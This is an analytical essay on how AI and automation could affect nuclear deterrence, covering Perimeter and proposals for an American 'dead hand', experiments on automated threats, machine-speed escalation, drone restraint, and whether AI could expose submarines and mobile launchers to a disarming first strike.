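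Both men had an interest in making the machine sound benign, but the argument is sensible. A system meant to reassure a country's own leaders does not need publicity. The United States publicised its equivalent, which relied less on automation, and the Soviet Union knew about it. From 1961 to 1990, the United States kept a command aircraft in the air at all times, with people on board who could order a launch if the command centres on the ground were destroyed.

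### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) proposes an American system that would go further than Perimeter. Lowther and McGiffin argue that new Russian and Chinese weapons are shrinking the time a president would have to respond. A submarine-launched missile takes about 15 minutes to reach the United States, but a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. Under their proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to various kinds of attack, and an AI system would detect the attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the launch. The system would assess an attack still on its way, whereas Perimeter's sensors only had to establish that nuclear weapons had exploded and that the leadership was silent.

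Lowther and McGiffin also list three alternatives, which are building forces better able to survive a surprise attack, adopting a policy of pre-emption, and deploying weapons that would put Russia and China under the same time pressure until they agreed to arms control. They admit that AI often fails and that it could not learn nuclear war by repetition the way a program learns the board game Go. They mainly argue that existing modernisation plans do not deal with the shrinking time to respond to an attack.

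O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputes that claim. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary ballistic missile, but it is slower over long distances, which gives leaders more warning. The nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo can threaten ports but not a command centre in Nebraska. Submarines could already fire cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War, and the United States dealt with that danger by dispersing its leaders. O'Brien also doubts that an automated system would have reliable information, as a Go program does about the positions of the pieces. An enemy would feed the system false data before a war and destroy its sensors and communications once the war began.

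O'Brien's alternatives are mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, and sealed instructions aboard missile submarines. Britain's prime minister already writes such instructions, telling submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. The instructions solve the problem that worries Lowther and McGiffin, because a submarine commander who survives the attack has days to confirm what happened. An automated system would have minutes, and a false alarm could cause it to start a nuclear war. Automation would also add little credibility to the threat of retaliation in this case, since few governments doubt that the United States would answer a nuclear attack on its own territory.

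### An experiment with automated threats

Automation could add more credibility to threats that people would otherwise doubt. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this with a scenario set in 2030. In the scenario, Russia, still led by Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and warns the alliance not to attack Russian troops with missiles or strike aircraft. They chose Russia partly because, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, it has not publicly committed to human control of nuclear weapons.

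Participants read up to three versions of the warning. The ambiguous version said only that Russia's radars and satellites could detect a NATO attack, and did not mention nuclear weapons. In the explicit version, Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. The automated version added that Russia's AI systems would launch by themselves if they detected one. British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on.

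The first study, in September 2023, used 800 members of the British public. All read the ambiguous warning, and then half read the explicit threat and half the automated one. The second, in February 2024, used about 1,060 people and milder wording, which left out a sentence stating that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The third, in October 2024, used 117 members of the British parliament, who read all three versions.

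The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under Putin's control.

| Effect of automation | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% for both) |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
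| Believed chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the 2023 sample, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the threat under Putin's control. Between 42 and 47 per cent still supported using missiles or aircraft.

Explicit threats also had a clear effect. The earlier version of Schwartz and Horowitz's paper reports that 35 per cent of the 2023 sample thought nuclear use likely after the ambiguous warning, compared with 56 per cent after one of the two nuclear threats. Support for defying Russia fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Among MPs, the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use rose from 34 to about 39 per cent, whether or not a computer was in charge.

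The theory holds that automation makes a threat more believable, and that people yield because they believe it. Both effects appeared only in the first study, which had the strongest wording. In the second, people found the automated threat more believable but were not significantly less willing to defy it. MPs were less willing to defy it but did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer. They also suggest that MPs may have thought an automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. Either is possible, but the researchers proposed both explanations after seeing the results. With only 117 MPs, a difference of nine percentage points amounts to about ten people.

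*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls the effects "meaningful but modest". The answers also fit poorly with the 1 per cent threshold calculated earlier. Many participants supported military action even though they thought a nuclear strike was quite likely. They may have considered the loss of Estonia a disaster in itself, or expected a single nuclear explosion rather than a full war. They may also have been braver in a questionnaire than they would be in a real crisis. Real ministers would have allies to consult and could try to negotiate. British soldiers might also already be fighting, because Britain leads NATO's force in Estonia.

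Threatening nuclear use also provoked a backlash. Compared with the ambiguous warning, the two nuclear threats made people in the 2023 sample see Russia as more dangerous, raised support for a significant increase in military spending, and lowered support for nuclear disarmament. Automation did not significantly add to any of these effects, so the backlash came from threatening nuclear use openly. The backlash would also be slow, since rearmament takes years and a crisis may last days.

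The public's fear of accidents might discourage a government from building such a system, but similar fear might also make the other side yield, as the climber at the edge hopes. MPs' estimates of the risk of an accident hardly changed, so leaders may be less wary of automation than voters are.

### Why software is a weak commitment

Brinkmanship resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, because the other driver sees it happen and knows that the wheel cannot come back. But when a state hands control of retaliation to a launch program, its adversary cannot see the handover or know that it is irreversible.

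The leader who orders the system on can also order it off, and would have an excellent reason to do so once the rival had crossed the line. This possibility could undo the effect of the threat. In the earlier calculation, a 5 per cent chance that the system was real raised the believed risk of war to 5.5 per cent. If the rival also thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the leader would switch off a real system in time, the risk becomes

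0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0098

That is just under 1 per cent, so the rival can stand firm again. A leader could strengthen the threat by removing the off switch, but would then have no way to stop a launch after a false alarm. Programmers could also change what triggers the system, for example by making it ignore strike aircraft, and the change would not be visible from outside.

A government could also pretend to have such a system. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that if automated threats work, states have a reason to bluff, since they would get the benefit without the risk. A rival could not verify the claim by inspection, because no state would show a rival its launch code and risk exposing a weakness. Even if it did, the rival could not tell whether the same code was running on the real system. A test launch would not help much either. The 1984 rehearsal proved that a rocket could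 relay a firing order to a missile, but foreign observers could not have seen whether a person or a machine gave the order.

In the experiment, British and American intelligence removed this doubt by confirming that the system was on. In a real crisis, spies or intercepted messages might provide some evidence. A public announcement would also be some evidence, because a leader caught bluffing would be less likely to be believed the next time. Schwartz and Horowitz add that the claim that the system is on may be more believable from an autocrat who distrusts the army, or from a government that is losing a war. But a government in either position might also have good reason to bluff.

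Automation would add little credibility to a conventional threat such as sinking an invasion fleet with drones, which is believable already.

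## Crisis stability and the effect of machine speed

Two governments that both want peace can still end up at war if each fears that the other is about to attack. Schelling illustrated the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called the military version the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

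### When it pays to strike first

A simple model compares two costs. Let *F* be what a government expects to lose if it strikes first, and *S* what it expects to lose if the enemy does. Peace costs nothing. If the government puts the chance of an enemy attack at *q*, waiting has an expected cost of *q* × *S*. A government that weighs only these quantities strikes when

*q* × *S* > *F*, or *q* > *F* / *S*

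Suppose a government would suffer 100 units of harm if it were struck first and 60 if it struck first itself. It strikes when it thinks an enemy attack is more than 60 per cent likely. If striking first would bring only 20 units of harm, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Survivable nuclear forces make striking first almost as harmful as being struck, because the victim can still retaliate. If striking first would bring 95 units of harm, the government should wait unless it is almost certain of an attack.

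*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) made this kind of comparison for the superpowers and found no undue instability. It warned that simply cutting the number of weapons might reduce stability, because the type of weapon and its basing mattered more. For example, if each side had 100 missiles in fixed silos, with ten warheads on each missile, and destroying a silo took two warheads, one side could destroy all 100 enemy missiles with only 20 of its own. Halving both forces would not help, since ten missiles could then destroy fifty. But if every missile carried a single warhead, an attacker that fired all its missiles would destroy only half the enemy's silos.

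Schelling found that fear on one side does not feed fear on the other when both governments are calculating and know the odds. Suppose each side has a known 25 per cent chance of attacking through accident or madness. If each would strike first out of fear only when the chance of being attacked exceeded 60 per cent, neither does so, and each can work out that the other will not either. The risk from each side stays at 25 per cent. If striking first does the attacker less harm, and the threshold is therefore only 20 per cent, both strike at once and a moderate risk becomes certain war.

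Fear compounds when people act out of nervousness or rely on a fallible warning system. A radar crew can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking aircraft, and guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A frightened government tells its crews to demand less proof of an attack. That raises its chance of attacking by mistake, which frightens its rival into doing the same. If each side's chance of a mistaken attack is 2 per cent plus half of the other side's chance, both settle at 4 per cent. If it is instead 2 per cent plus nine-tenths of the other side's chance, both settle at 20 per cent.

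Schelling concluded that a government may gain by visibly weakening its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it. Agreements on how much proof to require before firing are harder to make because neither side can observe the other's instructions, and instructions are hardest to observe when they are settings in a program.

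### Where AI might reward the first mover

AI could lower *F* in a conventional war by making a surprise attack more thorough. Drones provide the clearest evidence. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 drones from trucks that it had driven close to Russian airbases. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20. Less than two weeks later, Israel opened its attack on Iran partly with drones that its agents had smuggled into the country to destroy air defences and missile launchers. With a few hours' warning, Russia and Iran could have moved or sheltered some of this equipment.

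After being attacked, Iran fired about 500 ballistic missiles at Israel over the following twelve days, and Russia kept bombing Ukraine. Surprise attacks work best against aircraft, ships and radars in the open, so a country that relies mainly on dispersed drones has less to lose by waiting.

For satellites, the advantage of striking first depends on how many the victim has. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected users to a single satellite, KA-SAT. Ukraine's armed forces were among the customers. They soon turned to Starlink, which uses thousands of small satellites, and Russia has never managed to shut it down across the country. Physically destroying satellites also endangers the attacker. When Russia blew up one of its own satellites in a test in November 2021, the debris forced the crew of the International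 Space Station, including two Russians, to take shelter.

Cyberattacks prepared in advance also reward early use, in this case because the intruder may lose access. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese hackers had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years. But defenders search harder during a crisis, so an intruder who waits may be shut out. Still, an intruder can rarely test the full attack beforehand, and victims can often repair the damage. Russia's many other cyberattacks on Ukraine in 2022 did little to slow the Ukrainian army.

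These cases suggest that surprise brings an advantage for the first hours or days of a war but seldom decides the outcome. Burdette's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* offers only a preliminary assessment of whether AI will favour hiding or finding, and attack or defence in cyberspace. RAND's *Disrupting Deterrence* found that a single technology is rarely the main reason deterrence fails, and that the risk is greatest when several work together. A combined attack on satellites, networks and airfields might have a far greater effect than any of the attacks described here, but no government has yet launched one against a major power.

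Nuclear weapons can offset some of the temptation to strike first. Suppose that in a conventional war a state would lose 20 by striking first and 100 by being struck, but that war also brings a risk of nuclear escalation with an expected loss of 300, whoever starts it. The losses become 320 and 400, and the probability of attack above which striking first is the better choice rises from 20 to 80 per cent. This depends on leaders believing that a conventional war could become nuclear.

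### Escalation that nobody ordered

Machine speed is a separate problem from first-mover advantage. A fast defensive system may leave an attacker worse off, and a surprise attack can benefit the attacker even when the war is slow. Speed is dangerous because automated systems may respond to each other in ways that neither owner foresaw, before anyone can intervene.

A harmless case from 2011 shows the mechanism. Two booksellers on Amazon used pricing programs for the same biology textbook. One program set its price just below the other's, and the other charged 1.27 times the first program's price. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised the price by about a quarter in every round, until one seller asked more than $23 million.

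Armed forces could write similar rules. Imagine that two navies program their drone fleets to keep at least a quarter more boats in a disputed strait than the other side has, and to open fire if more than 20 enemy boats come near. The first navy has four boats there, so the second sends five. The first then needs seven, the second nine, and the totals rise through 12, 15 and 19 until the second navy has 24 boats and the first navy's boats open fire. Both navies considered their rules defensive. Human officers following the same rules could also reach 24 boats, but they would have time to notice the pattern and call someone.

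The US stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010 is the best-documented case of fast programs interacting on a large scale. American regulators traced it to a fund that began selling about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures that afternoon. The fund used a program that was set to account for 9 per cent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This increased the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. At its lowest that day, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent.

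An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. The crash had other causes besides the interaction between programs. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt, and a London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same futures market with false orders.

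The flash crash is a limited parallel to war. Traders used a common exchange that could pause them all, whereas enemies have no shared authority that can halt the fighting, and a sinking, unlike a trade, cannot be undone. War would be more dangerous in these respects. But weapons also have to travel, and they run out of fuel and ammunition. The programs in the drone-boat example could send all their orders within a minute, but the boats might need hours to arrive, which would give commanders time to recall them. Cyberattacks and weapons already within range of each other have no comparable delay, so the flash crash is a better guide to those cases.

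Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, expected autonomous weapons to spread, provoke an arms race and make crises more likely to escalate. They based this on Cold War experience and on remotely piloted drones. A year earlier, Sauer had argued in the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* that nobody could test or foresee how two opponents' systems would interact. An army can test its own software thousands of times, but it cannot obtain the enemy's current version to test against. Altmann and Sauer wrote for the campaign group ICRAC that "when things threaten to get out of hand, slow is good," and they wanted a ban.

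Michael Horowitz, in an article and a talk both called *When Speed Kills* (2019), was less certain that autonomous weapons would make crises more dangerous. Armies have reasons of their own to avoid weapons they cannot control, and nobody yet knew what such weapons would be able to do. Horowitz worried most about how leaders would respond to speed. As a seminar summary in NTI's *Risky Business* puts it, fighting at machine speed can help a country win a war faster, but it can also make the country lose faster. A leader who expects to lose within hours has a reason to attack first or to hand more decisions to machines.

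In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a 2026 Texas National Security Review interview, Horowitz distinguished between two kinds of delegation. In the first, an autonomous aircraft may fight at machine speed on a mission that people assigned. In the second, which he considers much more dangerous, a commander lets an algorithm choose the targets and weapons for an entire campaign. Horowitz also expects the nuclear danger to be greatest in countries such as North Korea, which may doubt that their forces would survive an attack.

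As of the end of 2026, no two automated forces were publicly known to have started a war by accident. The fighting in Ukraine is only weak evidence about this risk, because the two sides were at war before they fielded drones with AI guidance. The closest military cases are one-sided accidents. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft after the system misidentified them. Johnson's *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* reports that US Army investigators partly blamed automation bias among the operators.

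RAND explored the problem with a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players managed an imagined conventional conflict between forces that used AI and autonomous systems. They could choose how much autonomy to give the systems, and they used that choice to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the systems then led to unintended escalation. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially an enemy's attempts to de-escalate.

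Together, these two findings mean that a government that increases autonomy to look determined also becomes less able to notice that the enemy is backing down, which makes a crisis harder to control. However, they come from a single exploratory game in which people decided how the imagined machines would behave. The game shows that experienced analysts found such escalation plausible, but it cannot show how likely it is. Researchers have since run games with AI models as the players. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) discusses one such game, about a border dispute between two nuclear powers, and answers the question in its title with "We Don't Know."

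### The stability-instability paradox

Stability between nuclear forces may encourage smaller conflicts. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described this possibility, now called the stability-instability paradox, in 1965. If both governments are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each can fight over a border or a ship with less fear of the consequences. In the earlier calculation, they would stop adding the 300 for nuclear escalation, and the threshold for striking first would fall back to 20 per cent.

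Pakistan's incursion into Kashmir in 1999 is the usual example of a stable nuclear balance making limited war seem safer. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before, and India kept its air force on its own side of the Line of Control, which divides the region. But the political scientist S. Paul Kapur argues that Pakistan, as the weaker conventional power, was counting on India to fear that a larger war might turn nuclear. The disagreement is about how separate conventional and nuclear war are. Schelling thought they were never fully separate, and compared limited war to a series of tripwires, each with some chance of setting off a general war.

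Drones allow a similar test at a lower level, because they make a clash safer for the side that sends them. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the following month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. President Trump approved strikes, then called them off, saying they would have killed about 150 people. "We had nobody in the drone," Trump said, adding that a crew would have made a big difference. The United States responded with a cyberattack. That December, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, and within days the United States bombed the militia it blamed.

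*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested the same idea with 28 participants who had military experience. They worked in seven teams, each with 30 minutes to plan the American response after a fictional country shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft. In otherwise identical scenarios, four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

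| What teams did or discussed | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Recommended a recovery mission | 1 (only "if easy") | 2 |
| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Wanted to punish the attacker | 0 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone still responded, with diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or shows of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. Seven teams is a very small sample, but all three that lost a crewed aircraft recommended strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the three strike recommendations would have fallen on those three teams only once in 35 times.

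The game could not separate the effect of losing a crewed aircraft from the effect of losing its crew. To address this, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American officers, using scenarios in which the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. On average, the officers favoured a tougher response to the loss of a crewed aircraft even when the pilot survived. All the participants were American, however, and none was an elected leader. Leaders have sometimes held back after losing a crew. When North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 Americans, President Nixon sent warships but ordered no strikes. President Kennedy did not retaliate when a Soviet missile killed a U-2 pilot over Cuba in 1962.

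Lin-Greenberg also sees a danger that leaders who risk only machines may start more confrontations, which Vercesi (2026) reports as "moral hazard" in *The Remote Revolution*. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, likewise warned that armed drones may make force seem less risky than it is. The other side may also be quicker to shoot at a drone than at a crewed aircraft. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* notes that NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory, but intercepted three Russian fighter jets that flew into Estonian airspace in September 2025 without shooting them down.

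Whether drones make a major war less likely therefore depends on how many more incidents they cause. Ten incidents a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of leading to war, would give an 18 per cent chance of at least one war that year. A hundred incidents with a 0.2 per cent chance each would give almost the same result. Lin-Greenberg's games measure the fall in risk per incident, but nobody has good figures for the rise in incidents.

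The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 shows that drone clashes do not always stay small. After militants killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and both sides then sent large numbers of drones across the border. India said that Pakistan launched 300 to 400 in one night. By 10 May they were firing missiles at each other's airbases, and they agreed to a ceasefire that day. The drones may not have caused the escalation, since India had begun with missiles and air-launched weapons, but they did not replace more dangerous attacks.

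The restraint that Lin-Greenberg found also weakens deterrence. Troops and aircrew stationed near an ally's border help deter an attack because killing them would make retaliation more likely. Drones provide a weaker guarantee of retaliation, and RAND's wargame likewise suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones.

Most of this research involved drones that people controlled remotely. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News that the effect of greater autonomy is still an open question. The evidence on restraint concerns countries that lost a machine. If an autonomous drone mistakenly killed a ship's crew, the victims' government would have deaths to avenge, and it might suspect that someone had ordered the attack.

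## Whether AI could expose nuclear forces to a first strike

Nuclear weapons discourage a surprise attack only if enough of them would survive it. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a state could take away a rival's ability to retaliate in three ways. It could destroy the whole arsenal at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could cut the links that carry launch orders, or it could shoot down whatever the rival managed to launch. AI might help with all three, and an attacker could combine them.

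### How nuclear forces survive and how AI might reach them

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines, but modern submarines are quieter than much of the sea around them. In February 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither heard the other. AI could combine faint signals from many instruments, a process called sensor fusion. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed alongside Lalwani, mentions sonar, magnetic detectors that respond to a steel hull, satellite radar that might pick up a submarine's wake, and underwater drones.

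To destroy a country's nuclear-armed submarines in a first strike, an attacker would have to track every one of them until the attacking weapons arrived, because a submarine moving at 20 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area larger than Switzerland six hours after the last contact.

Recent technical work gives little support to the idea that the oceans are becoming transparent. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. The only real improvement, an incremental one, came from using AI to process passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal. Sanchez found no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that are hard to find today. Stefanick (2025) points out in *Undersea nuclear forces* that the same technology can also protect these submarines. Russia and China keep their missile submarines fairly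 close to home, where underwater sensors could warn them of approaching hunters.

Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels or under netting and move at night or beneath cloud. AI is well suited to searching for them, because satellites collect far more images than analysts can examine, and a program can learn what the trucks look like from pictures of military parades. Speed matters most, because a truck can drive away after it is seen. Suppose a truck can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, and one warhead wrecks every truck within three kilometres. If the last sighting is 30 minutes old when the warheads land, the attacker needs at least 45 of them to cover every place the truck could have reached. If the sighting is five minutes old, a few are enough.

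Real hunts for mobile launchers have gone much worse than this suggests. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew more than a thousand sorties against Iraq's Scud launchers, and a later US Air Force survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any. In June 2025, Israel claimed to have destroyed roughly half of Iran's launchers, but it took twelve days and flew over much of the country almost unopposed. A disarming nuclear strike would have to succeed within minutes or hours. Thomas MacDonald's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Hide and Seek*, examined tracking by satellite radar and found that cheap countermeasures, many already available, would defeat it. Lalwani's examples include netting over roads and decoy trucks.

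Silos stay in one place, so they rely on thick concrete, large numbers and the option of launching before enemy warheads arrive. Two warheads that each have an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo will together destroy it 96 per cent of the time. An attack on 400 silos with two such warheads each would leave about 16 missiles. AI adds little to the search for silos, though it might help engineers build more accurate missiles.

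Nuclear command links are duplicated so that they can survive an attack. Lalwani says the American network includes more than 150 systems, among them satellites, radars and aircraft, and that some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten these networks, but also the hardest to assess. An intruder would have to stay hidden in some of the best-protected networks in the world and could not rehearse the attack on them. Even a successful attack might only delay retaliation, because British submarine commanders carry sealed orders and Russia has a backup launch system called Perimeter.

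### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

A first strike has to destroy nearly all of an opponent's nuclear forces, so even a small chance of failure against each target matters. If the attack on each target succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all *n* targets is *p*ⁿ.

| Chance of destroying each target | All 12 submarines | All 100 mobile launchers |
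|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 54% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 89% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Even 95 per cent is hard to reach, because an attacker has to detect the submarine, fix its position, get a weapon there and sink it. If each step works 99 per cent of the time, the attacker has a 96 per cent chance of sinking any one submarine and a 62 per cent chance of sinking all twelve.

If the attacker's losses from retaliation would be a hundred times its possible gain, as in the earlier example, it would need a 99.92 per cent chance of sinking each of the twelve submarines for a strike to make sense. A single surviving submarine would be a disaster for the attacker, since one can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

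The chance that a first strike could destroy a country's missile submarines depends heavily on how many it has. The United States has fourteen nuclear-armed missile submarines, according to the Hoover Institution, but those in port are easy targets. Britain has four and usually keeps only one at sea. If an attacker could destroy those in port and had a 95 per cent chance of sinking the one at sea, it would have the same chance of destroying the whole fleet.

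The weakest assumption in the table is that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Suppose instead that one new detection method has a 95 per cent chance of exposing all twelve submarines and otherwise exposes none. Each boat faces the same risk as before, but the chance of losing all twelve rises from 54 to 95 per cent. Failure also becomes worse for the attacker, because it leaves all twelve boats, whereas a failed attack with independent attempts usually leaves one.

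After a breakthrough of this kind, the defender should build a different kind of force, because the new method would also expose any additional submarines of the same type. For example, if the attacker also had to destroy 100 mobile launchers, with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, its overall chance of success would fall from 95 to 35 per cent.

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect strike. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that defences would only have to stop the missiles that survived. That would still be hard. If one submarine fired 100 warheads and the defences had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, about ten would get through. If the chance of stopping each one were 99 per cent, the chance of stopping all of them would still be only 37 per cent.

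### The case that arsenals are becoming vulnerable

The strongest warnings about a first strike began before the current wave of AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argued that more accurate weapons were making thick concrete less protective and better sensors were making nuclear forces harder to hide. The distance at which an explosion can destroy a silo grows only with the cube root of the explosion's power, so halving a missile's average miss distance does as much as making its warhead eight times as powerful. Lieber and Press concluded that the United States should improve its ability to destroy enemy nuclear forces and avoid cutting its own arsenal. In FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), Bracken extended the warning to AI.

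*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn 2018) describes three workshops that RAND held in 2017 with nuclear and AI specialists. The participants disagreed about whether AI could track an enemy's nuclear forces by 2040. A group of mostly nuclear experts thought it could. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, thought states would protect their launchers by feeding misleading inputs to the tracking programs. The people who knew most about AI were thus more skeptical of it, but one workshop in 2017 is weak evidence of what AI can do now.

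Two officials who worked on nuclear policy in the Biden administration still disagreed in 2026, in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, about how long submarines can stay hidden. Chris McGuire thinks it unwise to count on hiding submarines hundreds of feet long even for the next five to ten years, because AI is so good at separating signals from noise. Pranay Vaddi does not think technology is close to making submarines easy to find, but he expects AI to intensify the competition under the sea.

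*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) warns that AI could find weaknesses in nuclear forces faster than governments can fix them. Work on the first of the new American Columbia-class submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class will serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. By contrast, the AI system AlphaFold took only a few years to reach today's accuracy in predicting protein structures, which would have taken until the 2070s at the 1994 to 2016 rate of progress. Some weaknesses may have no good fix. The paper recommends preparing many different ways to retaliate, including designs that the United States has developed but never deployed, and acknowledges that this could start a destabilising arms race.

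*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that disarming strikes have always been physically possible but too expensive. By the mid-2030s, AI might cut the cost of developing and making military equipment by a factor of ten. The leading country could then afford large constellations of radar and laser satellites to find missile-carrying submarines and trucks, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. The lasers could detect submarines down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather, and clouds cover about two-thirds of the Earth at any time.

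The cost estimates are the weak part of this argument. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration are roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI made all of that work free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require manufacturing to become about 70 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale expects some manufacturing costs to fall too, because the price of parts includes a lot of engineering. But in his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, and defence becomes attractive when the interceptor costs $100,000, which is a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor cost the same as the missile, and the attacker could still add cheap decoys.

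Winter-Levy mentions a possible American missile defense system costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could help such a system predict a missile's path or distinguish warheads from decoys, but the attacker controls what its decoys look like and can make its missile tests misleading.

Pimpale also thinks greater accuracy could weaken the nuclear taboo by allowing smaller warheads, which might keep deaths in the tens of thousands rather than the millions. Schelling's objection to small nuclear weapons would still apply.

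### Deception, complexity and plans that nobody can test

Edward Geist, who co-wrote RAND's account of the workshops, later argued in the book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that computers cannot be relied on to clear away the fog of war. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025) explains the two main reasons: an enemy can feed false information to sensors, so the attacker needs a theory about which data to ignore, and more data from the same doubtful sources cannot supply that theory.

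Geist's other reason is that software would struggle to compute which reports from different sensors refer to the same object. There are 479 million ways to match 12 contacts from one sensor with 12 from another, and more than two billion billion ways to match 20 with 20. Programs can quickly find the best match between two sensors without trying every possibility, but nobody knows a comparably quick method that always finds the best match for three or more.

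The computational limits do not prove that submarines are safe. Lin notes that they apply to the worst cases, while typical cases may be much easier and an approximate answer may be good enough. Such limits also usually rest on unproved assumptions about what computers can do quickly. Deception is a stronger reason to think submarines are safe, partly because defenders can use it to create the hard cases. Insight Turkey describes Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which combine false signals, radar deception and AI-made forgeries. Defenders also know their own forces best, so they can test their deceptions against a simulated attack, while the attacker has to guess what it will face.

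In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon expects AI to leave the main effects of nuclear weapons in place, even if it becomes superintelligent, because the defender has so many possible responses. He argues that a disarming strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps and that nobody could test it beforehand. Some of the defender's responses would work much better than others against a far more capable attacker.

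Some parts of an attack would still be difficult to test. A navy can test a tracking system in peacetime by checking whether submarines return to port when the system predicts, and Generous and colleagues expect AI to make especially rapid progress on problems like this, where answers are easy to check. But no one can rehearse destroying every submarine and launcher at once. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A long record of accuracy on other questions might make a president more willing to believe it, but the strike itself would still be untested.

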